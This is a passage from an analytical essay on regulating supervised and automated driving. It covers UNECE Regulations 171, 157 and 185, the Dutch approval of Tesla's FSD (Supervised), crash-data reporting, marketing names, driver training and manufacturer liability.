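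To prevent mode confusion, the display must clearly distinguish the supervised system from any self-driving system in the same car. When the driver switches the supervised system off, no other system may automatically take over the steering or speed. This addresses part of the danger that Kim described in work on mode confusion. However, the car may keep the automation on while the driver overrides it and let her make small steering corrections, so the regulation allows some shared steering.

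Makers must also give drivers free information, in plain language, about what the system can and can't do. They must not mislead customers about its limits or its level of automation. But according to the regulation, nobody can guarantee that drivers will read or understand the material.

The rules are weaker on a failure that drivers fear at roadworks, where the system doesn't notice it has reached the limits of what it can handle. They require only that the system "aim to" detect those limits. If it can't detect a particular limit, the manufacturer has to convince the approval authority that this doesn't make the system unsafe. The manufacturer also tells the authority whether the car keeps steering on ordinary roads where kerbs, parked cars or construction barriers mark the lane instead of paint, which would be useful for a driver to know at roadworks.

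Regulation 171 does little to address disuse. The system must be off every time the driver starts the car, and only a deliberate action can switch it on. This is sensible for safety, but a driver who never uses automation on a motorway where it would help will get no prompt to reconsider.

UNECE's members have been extending the rules on assisted driving quickly. A first series of amendments became binding on 26 September 2025 (United Nations, 2025), and a further series came up for a vote at the UN's vehicle forum in June 2026. According to *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026), from the European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety group, the further series would let cars overtake without asking the driver. Drivers could take their hands off the wheel on motorways but not elsewhere.

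ETSC objects that this makes the car more capable while leaving the driver fully responsible, and that looking at the road doesn't prove she is ready to act. Some governments also had doubts. The *ADAS task force status report to GRVA*, on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, records that China's representative asked whether there was evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough. The chair of the drafting group replied that each series added new uses and wasn't meant to correct safety defects. This reply doesn't answer the question, because a regulator would want to know how the existing uses had performed before adding more. Norway's representative welcomed the improved driver monitoring but worried that supervised systems were coming too close to self-driving ones.

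### The Dutch approval

The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) on 10 April 2026. The Next Web (2026) reports that the approval followed 18 months of testing and 1.6 million kilometres of driving in Europe, and describes it as an approval under Regulation 171. But the original version of that regulation requires drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, and Tesla's system lets them take their hands off.

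European law has a route, known as Article 39, for approving technology that doesn't fit existing rules. The maker must explain why its system is incompatible with the rules, describe the risks, and show with test results that the system is at least as safe as the rules require. A country can then grant a provisional approval valid on its own territory, and other countries can choose to accept it while the European Commission decides on approval for the whole EU. If the Commission refuses, the provisional approval lapses after six months. RDW notes that Ford used the same route for hands-free driving on motorways.

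Tesla's approval covers far more difficult roads than Ford's. *Dutch regulator RDW notifies EU of plan to approve Tesla FSD (Supervised)* (Alvarez, 2026) reports an RDW official's statement that drivers could use the system in all road conditions, including on narrow streets and routes that cyclists use. The driver stays responsible throughout. EVXL's *Tesla FSD Supervised Clears the Netherlands* (2026) describes the other conditions. Drivers may not read a newspaper, and sensors monitor whether their eyes are on the road and their hands are free to take over. If a driver isn't alert, warnings escalate and the system can temporarily lock her out.

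According to *Tesla Full Self-Driving (Supervised) officially approved in Netherlands* (Juurikas, 2026), RDW argues that this strict monitoring makes the system safer than other driver assistance. A driver approaching cyclists needs to know instead whether using the system under her supervision is safer than driving herself. RDW may have some evidence on this, since its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* mentions using data from recent Teslas without the system, presumably as a baseline. It also says that RDW continues to monitor the system on the road. RDW stresses that the American and European versions aren't comparable. A Dutch driver therefore can't infer from the incidents NHTSA is investigating that her car has the same faults, or from American safety figures that it is safe.

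Wider acceptance came more slowly than Tesla's supporters had hoped. In April, The Next Web wrote that Germany, France and Italy might follow within weeks and that recognition across the EU was a target for the summer. But on 23 June, Finland's transport agency, Traficom (2026), was still deciding whether to accept the Dutch approval, with particular attention to Finnish conditions. ETSC had sent RDW questions about the approval in April, and the Dutch minister had to explain it to parliament on 16 June.

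Authorities can reasonably disagree about the same system, because driving on narrow Dutch streets requires different abilities from driving on icy Finnish roads. This also gives drivers a reason not to treat approval as proof that their car can handle the road ahead. Authorities approve Level 2 systems on the assumption that the driver will correct their errors.

### Rules for conditional automation

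Regulators first allowed conditional automation on easy roads. The original version of UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* took effect in January 2021 and covered motorway driving at up to 60 km/h. A revision in force since January 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h. As the consultancy Plaut (2022) explains, the system may operate only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. These restrictions are similar to the limits cautious drivers place on their own use of automation, though regulators may simply have wanted to start where testing was easiest.

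The car must hand the driving back safely. When it issues a transition demand, it must also switch off any film or other entertainment on its built-in screens, but this doesn't cover the driver's own phone. If the driver doesn't respond to the demand, the car must bring itself to a stop, in most cases after waiting at least ten seconds. Ten seconds is long enough to grasp the wheel, but drivers in the Iowa simulator needed longer to drive normally again.

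Under Regulation 157, each country decides what the driver may do while the system is on. A driver could therefore be allowed to answer emails in a car in one country but not in the same car in a neighbouring country.

### The 2026 UN framework

On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle forum adopted rules for systems that do all of the driving, with or without a person ready to take over. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), the rules cover roads from motorways to complex city streets. The presence of cyclists and pedestrians on a road therefore no longer rules out approval in principle.

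The forum relies on a safety case rather than a maximum crash rate. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk. For example, a maker might identify the hazard of a car following the old white lines through roadworks, explain how the software avoids it, and support this with simulations, test-track runs and drives on real roads. The maker also needs an audited safety management system, an organised way of finding and controlling risks from development until the cars are taken out of service. Monitoring after the cars go on sale should reveal hazards that the tests missed, and the maker must report them and revise its safety case.

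UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* says that the car must drive at least as well as a competent human. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, by the law firm Sidley, points out that the draft rules gave no numerical threshold for this. Flexibility is useful because a single crash rate would suit neither a motorway nor a shopping street. But the American consumer organisation Consumer Reports (2026) told NHTSA that a comparison with a hypothetical driver isn't enough without objective criteria. It also wants independent experts to check each safety case, so that makers aren't judging themselves.

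The framework has separate provisions for the people inside the car. *The UN GTR for ADS*, by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, explains that if a system needs a person as a fallback, it must check that the person is ready before handing over control. If nobody responds, the car must bring itself to a safe state. This protects people better than asking the driver whether she is ready, which, as Feng pointed out, gives the car little information.

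In October 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed clarifying what happens when someone tries to switch off automated driving in a car that needs no human fallback. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the car would begin handing over control only if its system determined that the person was available to drive. A passenger frightened at roadworks might then be unable to take the wheel. This could protect road workers from a sleepy or drunk driver, but it would also remove the control that makes many people willing to use automation.

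The framework consists of two texts with different legal effects, a global technical regulation and UN Regulation 185. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country decides through its own procedures whether to adopt the global technical regulation. Sidley considers it almost certain that the United States won't copy that text into its own regulations. Regulation 185 would let countries that apply it recognise each other's approvals. It can't take effect before the end of January 2027, because a notice from the United Nations (2026) dated 30 July gives countries six months to object. UN News had expected the rules to take effect sooner, about a month after the vote. Regulation 185 will fail if more than a fifth of the parties object.

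Even when a car has UN approval, each country still decides who goes to court after a crash, who pays, and what a user may do during the trip. A driver will therefore need to know her own country's law to judge what she risks by relying on the car.

### Performance data and approval by road type

Requiring manufacturers to publish crash rates for each kind of road could correct both excess caution and excess trust, because the figures might be better or worse than drivers expect. Consumer Reports wants crash reports for self-driving systems to include the miles driven. Regulation 171 already requires manufacturers to give authorities yearly figures for serious crashes and distance driven, but it doesn't require them to separate city streets from motorways or to report how often drivers took over. ETSC wants a European agency set up to investigate crashes.

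Detailed categories contain few crashes. Tesla's European figures show 12 collisions in 102 million kilometres. If 1% of that distance was through roadworks and the collision rate was the same there, we would expect about 0.12 collisions at roadworks. To expect ten, a fleet would have to drive about 8.5 billion kilometres in total, which only the largest fleets could do. Makers could also report near misses and emergency takeovers, which are more common, but they would all have to define them the same way. Automation would still look safer at roadworks than it is if drivers switched it off at the worst ones.

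If regulators approved automated systems for one type of road at a time, people with more evidence than any driver has would decide where the automation could be used. This would mainly prevent excess trust, by keeping the automation off on roads where it hasn't been shown to work. It could also reassure an overcautious driver who knew that regulators had tested her car on streets like the one ahead.

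Roads are hard to classify, however. Regulation 171 has only two categories, "highway" and "non-highway", and the second includes both an empty country lane and a street full of cyclists. When drafters suggested adding a "highway-like road" category, China's expert said that it didn't fit China's road classes, and Norway's asked what safety benefit it would bring. Finer categories would also miss temporary hazards, such as cones that appear overnight on an approved motorway. Drivers might trust the automation more there because an authority had approved the road.

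### Names and training

Restricting names costs less than either of those measures. The British Act lets the government reserve certain words for authorised self-driving cars and makes it an offence to market other cars in a way likely to convince people that the cars can drive without monitoring. Under Regulation 171, makers should avoid terms that national authorities have found misleading. ETSC wants action against names like "Full Self-Driving" for cars that need supervision.

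Rules on the terms used to market driving automation mostly target excess trust. The AutonoDrive experiment suggests that a confident name and brochure together can lead drivers to overestimate what a car can do. But a ban on such names wouldn't stop an owner who understands the limits from reading his emails at the wheel, and a more modest name might make an already reluctant driver use the automation even less. Reserving such terms is therefore better than banning them. If only tested cars could be called "self-driving", the term would give a nervous buyer some grounds for trusting them.

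Training could correct both errors, but only if it teaches drivers where their own car fails. UNECE's text for Regulation 171 says that drivers need better education, and suggests common controls and signals so that what they learn in one car applies in another, but it does not require drivers to learn anything. A compulsory course could let them practise with failures they would not meet in a month of smooth motorway driving. But most drivers passed their test long ago, many borrow or hire cars, and an update can make a lesson wrong. Drivers taught by the in-car tutor lost their advantage in telling safe situations from unsafe ones within two weeks, so a single course at purchase would probably not be enough.

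### Moving liability to makers

In a Dutch survey reported by IO+, two thirds of drivers thought makers should be liable for crashes by self-driving cars. Makers write the software, have the data and can fix a fault in every car at once, so making them liable gives the strongest incentive to those who can do most to prevent crashes. It would also remove one of the reasons owners gave for switching the automation off, that they would have to answer for the car's mistakes.

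Making the manufacturer liable for crashes could worsen excess trust in supervised cars. If drivers caught 99% of the automation's dangerous errors while they were liable, but 95% once the manufacturer paid for everything, crashes from these errors would increase fivefold. The manufacturer would have to cut the errors to a fifth to offset this. Most drivers' attention might not fall that far, because they also care about their own safety, but few supervise well enough that it would be safe to give them less reason to stay attentive. A manufacturer might also try to avoid liability by having the car hand back control just before a crash, unless the law kept the manufacturer responsible for some time afterwards.

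The case for shifting liability from the driver to the maker is much stronger when the car doesn't need supervision, as in the British scheme. The person in the car then has no duty to watch the road, and a maker that must pay for crashes has a reason not to offer the system on roads it can't handle. For supervised cars, dividing fault as the Florida jury did gives both driver and maker some reason to be careful, but a driver can't know her share until after a trial. She has to decide whether to rely on the system long before that, so she is safest assuming she will bear all the blame.
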